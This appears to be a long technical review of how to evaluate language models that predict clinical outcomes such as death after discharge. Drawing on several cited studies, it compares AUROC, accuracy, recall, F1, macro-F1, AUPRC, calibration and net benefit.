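The difference between ranking patients and flagging them explains an apparent improvement from a method that Anil and colleagues proposed. The method searches a hospital's records for past patients whose notes resemble the new patient's, then places those notes and outcomes in the prompt. The idea is appealing because doctors also reason from similar cases. In their patients with glioma, a type of brain tumor, the AUROC of a 70-billion-parameter Llama-3 model rose from 0.742 to 0.813.

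Zhan and colleagues tested this idea on patients with 11 types of cancer in MIMIC-IV. They had 14,164 records from 13,351 adults, and in 2,282 of the records (16.1%) the patient died within 90 days of discharge. They reserved 5,666 records, including 912 deaths, for the final test and used the rest for development and as a library of examples. Qwen3-8B read one discharge summary per patient. If the summary was longer than 3,000 tokens, the model received only the first 2,000 and the last 1,000.

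The study gives accuracy and the share of patients predicted to die, but not recall. Recall follows from those two figures and the prevalence:

recall = (accuracy + share flagged − share who survived) / (2 × prevalence)

Given only the note and a prompt that explained the two possible answers, the model was 75.1% accurate and flagged 35.7% of patients. Averaged over the 11 cancers, 83.6% of patients survived and 16.4% died. Recall, the share of patients who died that the model flagged, was therefore (0.751 + 0.357 − 0.836) / 0.328, or about 83%.

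The table applies the same calculation to each version of the prompt and shows the results per 1,000 patients, of whom 164 die.

| Method | AUROC | Accuracy | Patients flagged | Deaths found | False alarms | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting survival for everyone | 0.50 | 83.6% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Note alone, original wording | 0.828 | 46.9% | 688 | 160 | 528 | 0.66 |
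| Note alone, fuller wording | 0.858 | 75.1% | 357 | 136 | 221 | 0.75 |
| Five random patients added | 0.809 | 82.7% | 184 | 87 | 97 | 0.69 |
| Five similar patients added | 0.818 | 82.8% | 181 | 86 | 95 | 0.69 |
| Note alone, fuller wording, fitted threshold | 0.858 | 86.5% | 89 | 59 | 30 | 0.65 |

The balanced accuracies are averages of the 11 cancers' own values, so they differ somewhat from what the counts in each row would give.

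Adding five similar patients made the model worse at ranking patients by risk, lowering AUROC from 0.858 to 0.818, even though accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.8%. The share of patients predicted to die fell from 36% to 18%, close to the true death rate. Per 1,000 patients, the model raised 126 fewer false alarms but missed 50 more deaths. Accuracy rose because it gives both errors equal weight, but it stayed below the 83.6% that comes from predicting survival for everyone.

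Among the five versions that used the model, the more accurate a version was, the fewer deaths it found. The original wording was the least accurate of the five and found nearly all the deaths by flagging more than two thirds of the patients.

For pancreatic, colorectal and bladder cancer, accuracy with similar examples equalled the majority baseline to one decimal place because the model's true positives and false positives were about equal in number. The AUROCs for these cancers were between 0.79 and 0.87, so the match was not a sign of majority-class collapse, in which a model gives every patient the same answer.

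### Getting the accuracy without the examples

If the examples raised accuracy only by making the model predict death less often, a higher threshold should do the same. Zhan and colleagues tested this with the scores from the note alone. For each cancer, they chose the threshold with the best accuracy among the development patients and applied it to the test patients. Accuracy rose to 86.5% and was higher than with either kind of example in all 11 cancers.

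These thresholds were 0.998 or higher, yet about a third of the patients flagged at them survived. A score of 0.998 from this model therefore doesn't mean that death is nearly certain. Accuracy is highest when the threshold is set where the risk of death is about 50%, so a score near 0.998 seems to correspond to about that risk.

With the fitted thresholds, the model flagged only 36% of the patients who died, and balanced accuracy fell from 0.75 to 0.65. Zhan and colleagues used these thresholds to show where the accuracy gain came from, and don't recommend them for clinical use. The test is convincing because fitting the thresholds didn't change the ranking of patients within each cancer.

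Setting a threshold this way requires patients whose outcomes are known. The researchers also tried a rule that doesn't need outcomes. It flagged every patient whose score was above average for their cancer. This still flagged 36% of patients, with an accuracy of 74.7%, so it didn't fix the over-prediction.

### Separating wording, examples and similarity

A prompt that includes examples of similar patients usually differs from an ordinary prompt in three ways at once: the wording of the question, the presence of examples and the similarity of those examples to the patient. Zhan and colleagues added a control for each difference.

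To control for wording, the researchers took the prompt used with the examples and removed only the two phrases that mentioned the examples. This "matched" prompt is the fuller wording in the table. Without any examples, changing from the original wording to the matched one raised accuracy by 28 percentage points and AUROC from 0.828 to 0.858. Without this control, the whole rise from 46.9% to 82.8% would have seemed to come from including similar patients as examples.

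As a control, the researchers drew the five example patients at random from the same library instead of choosing similar ones. Accuracy was 82.7%, about the same as with similar patients. Pooled over the cancers, AUROC was 0.006 higher with similar examples than with random ones (95% confidence interval −0.006 to 0.018). Before running the final test, the researchers decided to treat the two methods as equivalent if the whole interval lay within 0.03 of zero, and it did. They had already seen development results for three cancers when they chose that margin.

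A weak search method could also produce this result, so the researchers repeated the test with a stronger encoder, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, to find the similar patients. This time the AUROC was 0.021 higher with similar examples than with random ones, so similarity can help a little. But it was still 0.019 lower than with the note alone.

### How the displayed deaths changed the answers

The search did find patients who resembled the new one. They more often had the same type of admission and discharge destination. Using the share of deaths among the five similar patients as a risk score, without a language model, gave an AUROC of 0.72, below the 0.86 from the patient's own note.

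Zhan and colleagues measured how much each source of information affected the answer. They converted the model's scores to log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of one answer divided by that of the other, and fitted

score with examples = constant + b₁ × score from the note alone + b₂ × number of deaths shown

with all the variables rescaled to the same spread. If the examples had no effect, b₁ would be 1 and b₂ would be 0. With similar patients, b₁ was 0.55 and b₂ was 0.43. The number of deaths on display had nearly as much weight as the model's original reading of the note.

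Part of that weight could be legitimate, since a patient is more likely to die if similar patients died. The random examples are better evidence because the number of deaths among five random patients contains no information about the new patient. Even so, b₂ was 0.17, so the model was more likely to predict death when it was shown more patients who had died.

This would also explain why the examples reduced the number of flags. Most patients survive, so most examples show survival. For 48% of the test records, all five similar patients had the same outcome, and that outcome was nearly always survival.

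In another control, the researchers kept the five similar patients but shuffled their outcomes, so that a note about a survivor might end with the label for death. AUROC was 0.825 with shuffling and 0.818 without, so pairing each note with its correct outcome evidently helped the model little. The control is somewhat weak, though, because shuffling changes nothing when all five patients had the same outcome.

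Prompt length may also have contributed, because the examples made the prompt about six times as long. When the researchers replaced every note with a summary of up to 250 words, similar examples lowered AUROC by only 0.007, compared with 0.034 for full notes. Shorter examples might distract the model less, or they might be easier to read. The study didn't test a long prompt filled with irrelevant text, which could have helped separate these explanations.

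Much of the information missing from the model's answers was still present in its internal state. On the development patients, the model's answers had an AUROC of 0.795 when the prompt included similar examples. A simple classifier trained on the model's internal state from the same prompts reached 0.845. That state also contains information about the examples, so the classifier may have used their outcomes as well as the patient's note.

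### Hospice patients and the limits of one hospital

A discharge summary includes where the patient is going, and patients who go to hospice usually die soon. Of the 5,666 test records, 176 were for patients discharged to hospice, and 149 of them died within 90 days. The model could have achieved much of its AUROC by detecting the word "hospice".

Zhan and colleagues repeated the analysis without the patients discharged to hospice. The AUROC for the note alone fell from 0.858 to 0.840, so these patients account for only a small part of the note's predictive performance. Similar examples still lowered AUROC by 0.039 and random examples by 0.047. The remaining summaries may contain other signs of what the clinicians expected.

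All the patients came from one Boston hospital, and the researchers set the thresholds on patients from the same cohorts as the test patients. These thresholds might do worse elsewhere. The study also covers only one family of models, one type of note and one 90-day outcome.

This doesn't refute the findings of Anil and colleagues, who used other models and predicted survival over months or years. About 39% of their glioma patients survived past the cut-off, so five examples would usually have shown both outcomes. But they didn't test randomly chosen examples, so their study can't show that similarity caused the improvement.

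### Whether stronger models solve the problem

Qwen3-8B is small, and the best models of late 2026 are far more capable. There is good evidence that stronger models rank patients better, but very little that their yes-or-no answers need no adjustment.

Zhan and colleagues reran the main prompts with Qwen3-32B, which has four times as many parameters and had to be compressed to run on their hardware. With the note alone, it ranked patients slightly better than the smaller model, with an AUROC of 0.871 compared with 0.858. But its threshold was hardly better placed, and it still predicted death for 34% of patients, about twice the true rate. By the formula above, its recall was about 83%, the same as the smaller model's. Adding similar patients raised its accuracy from 77.0% to 85.0% but cut its recall to about 52%.

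*ClinicRealm* makes the best case for stronger models, because its best prompted models ranked patients better than the fine-tuned encoders did. But in predicting death from the first 24 hours of notes, DeepSeek-R1's AUROC was 0.028 higher than GatorTron's, and Zhu and colleagues tested the models on only 200 patients, 20 of whom died. With so few deaths, ranking one patient who died above all the survivors instead of in the middle of them adds 0.025 to the AUROC, which is nearly the whole lead.

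Zhu and colleagues also gave the encoders at most 512 tokens of each patient's notes, while the prompted models could take up to 8,192. The longer limit is a practical advantage of newer models, but it means the comparison doesn't show how well each kind of model uses the same text.

A model can also be strong on one outcome and weak on another. *Benchmark Results*, the project's online results page, lists an AUROC of 0.976 for DeepSeek-R1 in identifying deaths from discharge summaries. That task is easy because clinicians wrote the summaries after the outcome. The same model reached only 0.58 in predicting readmission from discharge summaries, compared with 0.87 for DeepSeek-V3, 0.85 for the far smaller Gemma-3-4B and 0.76 for GPT-4o.

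*ClinicRealm* reports its main results as AUROC and AUPRC, without recall at a stated threshold. The published paper gives some indication of how the models would flag patients through a review by five clinicians, who examined the reasoning behind 100 randomly chosen predictions of death or readmission. Each prediction came from the best language model for the task. Half were based on clinical notes and half on coded data. There were 15 true positives, 24 true negatives, 60 false positives and 1 false negative.

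In this sample, the models flagged 75 of 100 patients, although only 16 had the outcome. Recall was 15/16 (94%) and specificity was 24/84 (29%). The paper doesn't state the threshold, and 16 patients are too few for a precise estimate of recall. But 60 false alarms among the 84 patients without the outcome are too many to be due to chance. These models ranked patients best in the study, yet they flagged too many, as Qwen3-8B did.

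The newest results mostly use other kinds of input and report other measures, so they don't settle the matter. In *MedJev*, Lee, Sha and colleagues (2026) tested a nine-billion-parameter model on MIMIC-IV records converted into structured text, without clinical notes. The model predicted death in hospital with an AUROC of 0.926 without task-specific training. XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, reached 0.902 after training on up to 1,000 labelled patients, and the difference was not statistically significant. But MedJev's average predicted risk was 31.2%, while only 2.6% of the patients died.

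Lee and colleagues corrected this with two numbers, a and b, fitted to patients with known outcomes:

new log-odds = a × old log-odds + b

As long as a is positive, this doesn't change the order of the patients or the AUROC. It brings the predicted risks close to the true death rate, but the hospital still has to choose a threshold for flagging patients. Once the average risk is near 2.6%, a threshold of 0.5 would flag only the few patients who are more likely than not to die, so the hospital would need a much lower one. For yes-or-no outcomes, the study reports AUROC, AUPRC and two measures of the quality of the probabilities, none of which gives recall at a threshold.

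A stronger model doesn't always rank patients better. Zambrano Chaves, Argaw and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models are Approximate Survival Estimators*, asked GPT-5.6-Sol how long patients with cancer would live. The model read short vignettes that the researchers generated from structured data, not the original notes. For prostate cancer in one cohort, its average error was 5.5 years, compared with 6.6 for a statistical model trained on such patients. But it put only 75% of comparable pairs of patients in the right order, compared with 82% for the trained model. It ranked patients worse than the trained models did for all five cancers in both cohorts. The task was to estimate survival, so the results don't show which patients GPT-5.6-Sol would have flagged.

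Two other studies report figures closer to what a hospital needs. *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events* reports "top-10% lift", the rate of the outcome among the tenth of cases with the highest scores, divided by the overall rate. Multiplying lift by 10% gives recall when a hospital flags that tenth, so a lift of 4 means a recall of 40%. This measure suits a team that can follow up only a fixed number of patients. *LLM Augmented Intervenable Multimodal Adaptor for Post-operative Complication Prediction* (2026), which uses clinical and radiological data instead of notes, reports recall when the model wrongly flags 20% or 30% of the patients without complications. In the running example, 20% would mean 184 false alarms among the 920 survivors.

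Apart from lift, none of these results gives recall at a stated threshold for a leading 2026 model reading clinical notes. The claim that such models no longer need their thresholds adjusted is therefore untested. A hospital could test it on its own patients, but would need enough deaths among them. Lee and colleagues corrected their predicted risks with 50 to 200 labelled patients. At a death rate of 2.6%, 200 patients would include only about five deaths, so each death the model found or missed would change the measured recall by about 20 percentage points.

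## What averaged scores and merged categories conceal

Accuracy depends mostly on patients with the common outcome, so many researchers report a different single score, usually F1, an average of F1 over several classes, or AUPRC. Most of these are better than accuracy at exposing a model that flags nobody, but two models with the same score can still make very different mistakes.

### F1, macro-F1 and micro-F1

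F1, which is reported for the INSPECT models, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. A harmonic mean is closer to the smaller number than an ordinary average is, so a model needs both high precision and high recall to score well. Model B in the running example has a precision of 29% and a recall of 70%. The ordinary average of the two is 49%, while F1 is 41%, or 0.41.

F1 leaves out true negatives, so the 782 survivors Model B didn't flag don't count toward its score. F1 also gives missed deaths and false alarms equal weight. The F2 variant gives recall more weight, and Model B scores 0.54 on it, but choosing that weight means deciding how much more a missed death matters than a false alarm.

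F1 changes with prevalence even when a model's recall and specificity stay the same. If half of the 1,000 patients died and Model B kept its recall of 70% and specificity of 85%, its precision would rise to 82% and its F1 to 0.76. F1 scores from hospitals with different death rates are therefore not comparable.

To cover both classes, researchers compute a second F1 that treats the survivors as the patients to find. For Model B, this is 2 × 782 / (2 × 782 + 24 + 138), or 0.91. The macro average, or macro-F1, is the unweighted mean of the two F1 scores, 0.66. The micro average, or micro-F1, adds up the true positives, false positives and false negatives of both classes and computes one F1 from the totals. Each of Model B's 838 correct predictions is a true positive for one class, and each of its 162 errors is a false positive for one class and a false negative for the other. Its micro-F1 is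 2 × 838 / (2 × 838 + 162 + 162), or 0.84, which is also its accuracy. Micro-F1 equals accuracy whenever every patient belongs to exactly one class and the average includes all classes.

| | Model A (flags nobody) | Model B | Flagging everybody |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 for death | 0 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| F1 for survival | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.07 |
| Micro-F1 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.08 |

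Macro-F1 is higher for Model B than for Model A, as it should be. But it is also far higher for Model A than for a model that flags everybody, although neither can distinguish patients who will have the outcome from those who won't. If p is the prevalence, flagging nobody gives a macro-F1 of (1 − p)/(2 − p) and flagging everybody gives p/(1 + p). As the outcome becomes rarer, the first approaches 0.5 and the second approaches 0. At a prevalence of 8%, a model that flags nobody gets a macro-F1 of 0.48, which could be mistaken for mediocre performance.

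### Helpline calls

Operators of Lebanon's national suicide prevention helpline ask callers a standard set of questions about suicidal thoughts and record the answers. In *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls*, Ma, El Hachem and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models to predict those answers from call transcripts rather than clinical notes. A call was "at-risk" if the caller wished to be dead or had general thoughts of suicide, and "high-risk" if the thoughts involved a method, an intention or a plan. In the test data, 39 of 75 calls (52%) were at-risk, and 18 of 60 calls (30%) in a separate set were high-risk. The labels are the operators' assessments, and nobody observed what the callers later did.

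One small model answered "no" for every call in the high-risk task. It had a recall of 0%, an accuracy of 70% and a macro-F1 of 41 on a scale of 0 to 100. In the at-risk task, three encoders flagged all or nearly all calls and had macro-F1 scores between 34 and 37. Ma and colleagues conclude that macro-F1 alone can't distinguish a model that misses every caller in danger from one that flags everybody.

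However, their comparison mixes two tasks with different prevalences. By the formulas above, flagging everybody in the high-risk task would score 23, and flagging nobody would score 41. In the at-risk task, the scores would be 34 and 32. So the conclusion is right when the classes are about equal in size, but when the outcome is rare, a model that flags nobody gets a higher macro-F1 than one that flags everybody.

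The study's other results contain better evidence against macro-F1. Two of the fine-tuned models, AceGPT 8B and the encoder AraBERT, had the same macro-F1 on the same 60 calls. For each model, only one number of false alarms is consistent with its published macro-F1 and recall.

| High-risk calls | Macro-F1 | Found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| AceGPT 8B | 67.2 | 6 of 18 | 1 of 42 |
| AraBERT | 67.2 | 15 of 18 | 16 of 42 |

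A macro-F1 of 67.2 doesn't show how many calls a model flags or how well it ranks them. A supervisor who reviewed every flagged call would listen to 7 calls with AceGPT 8B and 31 with AraBERT. Ma and colleagues argue that an unnecessary review takes a few minutes while a missed caller could die, which favors AraBERT. But AceGPT 8B ranked the calls better, with an AUROC of 0.83 against 0.73, so with a lower threshold it might find as many callers with fewer false alarms.

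Ma and colleagues recommend reporting recall for the high-risk class alongside macro-F1. Recall would have exposed the model that flagged no patients as high-risk, but it was 100% for the encoders that flagged every patient, so it is informative only alongside specificity or precision.

### Rare diagnoses

Macro and micro averages differ more when there are many classes and some are rare. In *Automated ICD Classification of Psychiatric Diagnoses*, Ortega, Lara-Cabrera and colleagues (2026) trained models to assign diagnosis codes to short free-text descriptions written by clinicians in Spain. Experts had labelled 79,048 of these descriptions with one or more of 85 codes. Assigning codes is easier than predicting an outcome, because the clinician has already made the diagnosis and the model only has to match it to a code.

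The best model, a fine-tuned encoder called e5_large, reached a micro-F1 of 0.866 and a macro-F1 of 0.804, but it never correctly predicted four of the codes. Three of them had only 1, 2 and 10 examples, so those failures are unsurprising. The fourth, F32.3 (a depressive episode with psychotic symptoms), had 55 examples and is a diagnosis a psychiatric service would not want to miss.

These four failures hardly affect the overall scores. The test set held about 11,900 descriptions, each with at least one code, so the 68 examples make up at most 0.6% of the codes to find. Finding all 68 would have raised the pooled recall from 0.827 to 0.832 at most. Macro-F1 is more sensitive because it weights all 85 codes equally, however rare they are. Leaving out the four codes would raise it from 0.804 to 0.844. But even 0.804 looks good, and a reader could not tell from it that any code scored zero.

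The choice of average also influenced which encoder the researchers fine-tuned. They first compared encoders without fine-tuning, then fine-tuned only the one with the highest micro-F1, e5_large, because fine-tuning all of them would have taken too many resources. It had a micro-F1 of 0.862 and a macro-F1 of 0.757. If they had chosen by macro-F1, they would have picked a different encoder, which had a micro-F1 of 0.858 and a macro-F1 of 0.780.

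They also used micro-F1 to choose the training settings. One setting controlled how much extra weight the rarer codes received during training, from 0 for none to 1 for the full correction, and the configuration with the best score used 0. More weight might not have improved the results for F32.3, but rare codes contribute so little to micro-F1 that better predictions for them would hardly affect which settings were chosen.

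### Merged categories

Merging categories before counting can hide failures too. Gabriel and Olawuyi (2026), in *IyawoBench v2.0*, asked three models to decide whether patients with fever at Nigerian primary health centres should stay for treatment, go to hospital that day or go to hospital immediately. An earlier version of their benchmark had counted an emergency as caught if the model recommended either kind of referral. By that count, Llama 3.1 8B caught all 100 emergencies, but it recommended immediate referral for only 23. It recommended same-day referral for the other 77, which Gabriel and Olawuyi take to mean a delay of up to 24 hours. Some of the emergencies were cases of meningitis and sepsis, where such a delay can be fatal.

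Gabriel and Olawuyi generated 200 cases of fictional patients from summary statistics of 1,200 visits to 19 health centres. Each case lists structured data, such as age, temperature, blood pressure, symptoms and the result of a malaria test, instead of a clinical note. The correct answers come from treatment guidelines. Half of the cases are emergencies by design, a far larger share than a clinic would see. Both researchers work for the company whose software recorded the original visits.

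| | Emergencies referred at all | Emergencies referred immediately | Same-day referrals wrongly kept at the clinic | Patients correctly kept at the clinic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 4 of 60 | 21 of 40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 21 of 60 | 31 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100 of 100 | 23 of 100 | 29 of 60 | 38 of 40 |
| "Refer today" for everyone | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 60 | 0 of 40 |

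The lenient score is useless here because labeling every patient "refer today" also scores 100%. The two larger models sent every emergency to hospital immediately, so the delay isn't common to all language models. But they misjudged many of the 60 same-day patients. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent 51 of them to hospital immediately, and Llama 3.3 70B kept 21 of them at the clinic.

The counts also make it possible to check the paper's own summaries, some of which are wrong. The paper reports that all three models have at least one of the failure modes it defines, but by those definitions Claude Sonnet 4.6 has none. It also lists "systematic downgrade bias" for Llama 3.3 70B, which downgraded no emergencies. The paper then combines the errors into an average penalty per patient, with larger penalties for more dangerous mistakes. Using its "balanced" penalties, it reports an average of 1.86 for Llama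 3.3 70B, but the counts give between 0.91 and 1.00. It also reports a lower average for Llama 3.3 70B than for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but according to the counts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 has the lower average.

Combining outcomes in studies of hospital patients carries the same risk. Suppose 80 patients die, another 240 return to hospital, and a model predicts "death or readmission". If it flags 216 of the readmitted patients and 8 of those who die, its recall is 70% (224/320) for the combined outcome but 10% (8/80) for death.

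### Two versions of the same note

Zhang and Beheshti (2026), in *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*, gave 15 open models clinical notes in English, Chinese or Japanese and asked whether each note contained a medical error. Detecting errors is a different task from predicting outcomes, but it allows an unusually strict test. The notes came in pairs that differed by an inserted error, usually in one sentence. Each model was given one note at a time, and a pair counted as correct only if the model flagged the version with the error and cleared the other.

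When half the notes contain errors, a model that always answers "error" has a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 0.67, but gets no pairs right. Gemma 3-4B came close to always answering "error". On one English test set, it had an F1 of about 0.68 but got 5.5% of pairs right. GPT-5 mini, tested on the same set for comparison, had a slightly lower F1 of 0.66 but got 42.3% of pairs right. On three of the four test sets, none of the three models with the best F1 was among the three with the most correct pairs.

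Thirteen of the 15 open models got fewer than 25% of pairs right, which is what a coin toss would achieve. The main reason is that they usually gave both versions the same verdict. Zhang and Beheshti don't report how often, but it follows approximately from their other figures:

share with the same verdict = recall + specificity − 2 × share of pairs with both right

This gives 65% for Qwen 3-32B, the best of the open models, and 92% for Gemma 3-4B. A coin toss would give the same answer half the time.

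A model can score below 25% and still do better than guessing. Qwen 3-8B got both versions right in 12% of pairs and, by the same arithmetic, both wrong in only about 6%. When it gave the two versions different verdicts, it was right about twice as often as wrong. Qwen 3-32B was right about four times as often as wrong.

Pairs are a hard test because the two notes share almost everything, including the patient, the illness and the writing style. In an ordinary test set, a model can raise its score by reacting to long notes or alarming words if these are more common in one class. Within a pair, only the altered text can justify different answers. The models often located this text but failed to judge whether it was wrong. On one English test set, when a model flagged both versions, the evidence it quoted from the erroneous note included the altered sentence 69% of the time on average, compared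 with 13% for a sentence picked at random.

Gemma 3-4B's balanced accuracy of 51% shows that it could barely tell the notes apart. Zhang and Beheshti therefore overstate their case when they argue that, with accuracy this low, only paired scoring can separate real ability from a preference for one answer. Paired scoring is also hard to apply to deaths and readmissions, because researchers can change one sentence in a note but can't find out whether the patient would then have lived.

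### The dispute over AUPRC

Unlike F1 and paired scores, AUPRC (the area under the precision-recall curve) does not depend on a threshold. Many researchers recommend it over AUROC when the outcome is rare.

Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, used simulated data to show that AUROC can stay the same when precision falls. They combined 1,000 positive cases with either 1,000 or 10,000 negative ones. At one threshold, a model found 500 of the positives and wrongly flagged 16% of the negatives. This meant 160 false alarms and 76% precision in the first dataset, but 1,600 false alarms and 24% precision in the second. The AUROC was 0.8 both times because it doesn't depend on prevalence, while the AUPRC fell.

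They also compared five programs that search for a certain kind of gene, using 13,555 candidates, of which 111 were real. The program with the best AUROC, 0.886, had an AUPRC of only 0.054. Another had a lower AUROC, 0.772, but about twice the AUPRC, 0.106. So the choice of measure can change which model ranks first, as well as how good the results look.

*Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer* (2026), which uses laboratory values instead of notes, points out that a model with a high AUROC can have low precision among its top-ranked patients. *BiPETE* (2025), which predicts alcohol and substance use disorders from health records, describes AUPRC as well suited to rare outcomes when missing a case has serious consequences.

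McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reply that rarity is the wrong reason for choosing AUPRC. They rewrite both areas in terms of the false positive rate, the share of patients without the outcome whom the model flags:

AUROC = 1 − average of (false positive rate)

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − prevalence) × average of (false positive rate / share of all patients flagged)

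Each average is taken over the patients who have the outcome, with the quantity in brackets calculated at a threshold equal to each patient's score. Prevalence is fixed for a given dataset, so when comparing models on it, the only difference between the two averages is that one divides by the share of patients flagged. That share is small near the top of the ranking, so errors there count for more in that average.

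Suppose a model ranks ten patients, and the two who die (D) are in second and sixth place. Swapping either of them with the survivor (S) just above would improve the ranking.

| Ranking, highest risk first | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| S D S S S D S S S S | 0.69 | 0.42 |
| First two patients swapped: D S S S S D S S S S | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Fifth and sixth swapped: S D S S D S S S S S | 0.75 | 0.45 |

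Both swaps raise AUROC by the same amount, but the upper one raises AUPRC by 0.25 and the lower one by only 0.03. McDermott and colleagues prove that this holds in general. The more useful swap for a hospital depends on how many patients it can follow up. If the hospital flags one patient, the upper swap lets the model identify a death it would have missed. If it flags five, the upper swap changes nothing, while the lower one lets the model identify the second death.

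McDermott and colleagues therefore recommend AUROC when missing a case would do serious harm, the opposite of the advice in *BiPETE*. A hospital that wants to miss few deaths will set a low threshold, and errors at the top of the ranking won't change whom it misses. They recommend AUPRC for problems such as choosing which molecules to test in an expensive experiment, where only the top of the list matters. Their reasoning is sound, but AUROC isn't tailored to a hospital's needs either. Correcting the order of two patients at the bottom of the list, whom nobody would flag, raises it as much as correcting the order of two patients anywhere else.

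Their other objection is that AUPRC can favor groups with a higher prevalence of the outcome. Patients from these groups tend to fill the top of the ranking, where correcting a mistake raises AUPRC the most. In a simulation, 5% of one group and 1% of another had the outcome. When the researchers repeatedly chose the change that most improved overall AUPRC, the ranking improved mainly within the first group. In the more realistic version, where a change could also make the ranking worse, the ranking within the second group deteriorated. When they chose by AUROC, the ranking improved within both groups. Each group had only 100 or 200 people, so only one or two people in the second group had the outcome.

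The evidence from real data is weaker. McDermott and colleagues trained models on four tabular datasets, one from MIMIC, and compared groups by sex and race. The results were mixed where the groups had similar prevalences, and the predicted effect appeared where they differed more. The proof also assumes that the model's risks are perfectly calibrated for the group with the lower prevalence, and it covers only the extreme case where that prevalence approaches zero.

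The general claim that AUPRC is better for rare outcomes has spread with little support. McDermott and colleagues searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that made it. Of these, 167 cited no source for it, and another 135 cited only papers that don't make the claim.

Much of the disagreement comes from a difference in purpose. Saito and Rehmsmeier were evaluating finished models and wanted readers to see how many of the flagged cases would be real. McDermott and colleagues are mainly concerned with choosing between models before anyone knows how they will be used. A flattering AUROC of 0.89 doesn't matter for that choice as long as the better model gets the higher score.

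Like AUROC, AUPRC can't show that a threshold is badly placed, though Ma and colleagues recommend it partly for this purpose. They cite an encoder with an AUROC of 0.75 and an AUPRC of 0.47 as a model that ranks calls acceptably but makes poor decisions, yet both numbers measure only the ranking. *BiPETE* also reports precision, recall and specificity at three thresholds, which shows how the model's decisions would turn out at each.

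## False alarms, calibrated risk and net benefit

A model that flags every patient has a recall of 100%. Lowering the threshold never reduces recall, so a developer can find more of the deaths without improving the model. How low the threshold should go depends on how harmful a missed death is compared with a false alarm, and recall doesn't measure that.

The strongest objection to judging models by recall comes from the STRATOS initiative, an international group of statisticians that writes guidance on analysing observational studies. The initiative's paper *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2025) does not include recall among the four things it lists as essential to report: AUROC, a calibration plot, a measure of clinical utility such as net benefit, and a plot of the predicted risks for patients with and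 without the outcome.

### Measures that can favor wrong risks

The researchers assessed 32 measures by two criteria. First, a measure should be "proper", meaning that on average no model can score better on it than one that gives every patient their true risk. Second, it should measure either statistical performance alone or the value of decisions given a stated harm for each error. Seventeen measures met both criteria, 14 met one, and F1 met neither.

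Recall is an improper measure, meaning a model can score higher by giving wrong risks than by giving correct ones. Suppose a model gives every patient the correct risk and a hospital flags those at 10% or more. If the developer doubles all the risks, the hospital also flags patients with a true risk between 5% and 10%, so recall rises although the risks are now wrong. Halving the risks would raise specificity. Wrong risks can also raise accuracy unless the threshold is 50%, and balanced accuracy unless the threshold equals the prevalence.

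The preprint of the guidance, *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024), includes a real example using ADNEX, a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumor is malignant. ADNEX uses clinical and ultrasound measurements instead of notes. Of 894 women who had surgery, 434 had cancer, 23% more than the model predicted. Van Calster and colleagues corrected the predicted risks and compared the original and corrected versions at a threshold of 10%. The counts for the corrected version can be calculated from its published recall and specificity.

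| ADNEX at a 10% threshold | Original risks | Corrected risks |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 414 of 434 | 427 of 434 |
| False alarms | 164 of 460 | 269 of 460 |
| Accuracy | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| F1 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Net benefit | 0.443 | 0.444 |

Correcting the risks made accuracy and F1 much worse. The corrected version found 13 more cancers and raised 105 more false alarms, about eight for each extra cancer. A 10% threshold means accepting up to nine false alarms for each extra cancer found, so the correction was just worth making, and net benefit rose very slightly. The researchers fitted the correction to the same women they tested it on, so the example shows how the measures behave but provides little evidence of how well such corrections work on new patients.

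For models that support medical decisions, they advise against accuracy, balanced accuracy, F1 and AUPRC. They accept recall and specificity as descriptive measures if a study reports both alongside the essential ones. They accept precision and negative predictive value (the share of unflagged patients who don't have the outcome) on the same terms, and consider this pair more practical because a doctor knows whether the model flagged a patient but not yet what will happen to them.

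They also reject fixed targets such as "find at least 90% of the cancers", because the threshold needed to reach the target depends on the model's specificity and on the prevalence. To reach it, one hospital might have to accept five false alarms for each of the last few cancers found, and another might have to accept fifty.

### What calibration means

A model is calibrated if its predicted risks match how often the outcome occurs. Among patients with a predicted risk of 20%, about 20% should have the outcome. In the running example of 1,000 discharged patients, suppose Model B's scores sort the patients into four groups and the model flags the two groups at highest risk. The table compares two sets of predicted risks for these groups.

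| Patients | Deaths | Share who died | Calibrated risk | Inflated risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 6 | 1% | 1% | 10% |
| 206 | 18 | 9% | 9% | 52% |
| 144 | 26 | 18% | 18% | 72% |
| 50 | 30 | 60% | 60% | 95% |

Both sets of risks rank the groups in the same order, so they have the same AUROC. But the calibrated risks add up to about 80 deaths, the true number, and the inflated ones to about 320. A doctor who relied on the inflated risks would tell patients in the second group that they were more likely than not to die within 90 days, although 91% of them survive.

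Comparing the average predicted risk with the prevalence is the simplest check of calibration. MedJev, whose average predicted risk was 12 times the true death rate before correction, fails it badly. A model can pass this check and still give risks that are too extreme, with the high ones too high and the low ones too low. To detect this, researchers fit

log-odds of the outcome = a + b × log-odds of the predicted risk

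The slope b should be 1. It is below 1 if the risks are too extreme and above 1 if they are too close to the average.

A calibration plot gives more detail. It has predicted risk on the horizontal axis and the observed share of patients with the outcome on the vertical axis, so a calibrated model follows the diagonal. Van Calster and colleagues prefer a smoothed curve to a few grouped points. They also prefer the plot to any single number because it shows where a model overestimates or underestimates risk. The plot needs a lot of data. The early recommendations they cite were for at least 100 to 200 patients with the outcome, and many of the test sets described earlier have fewer.

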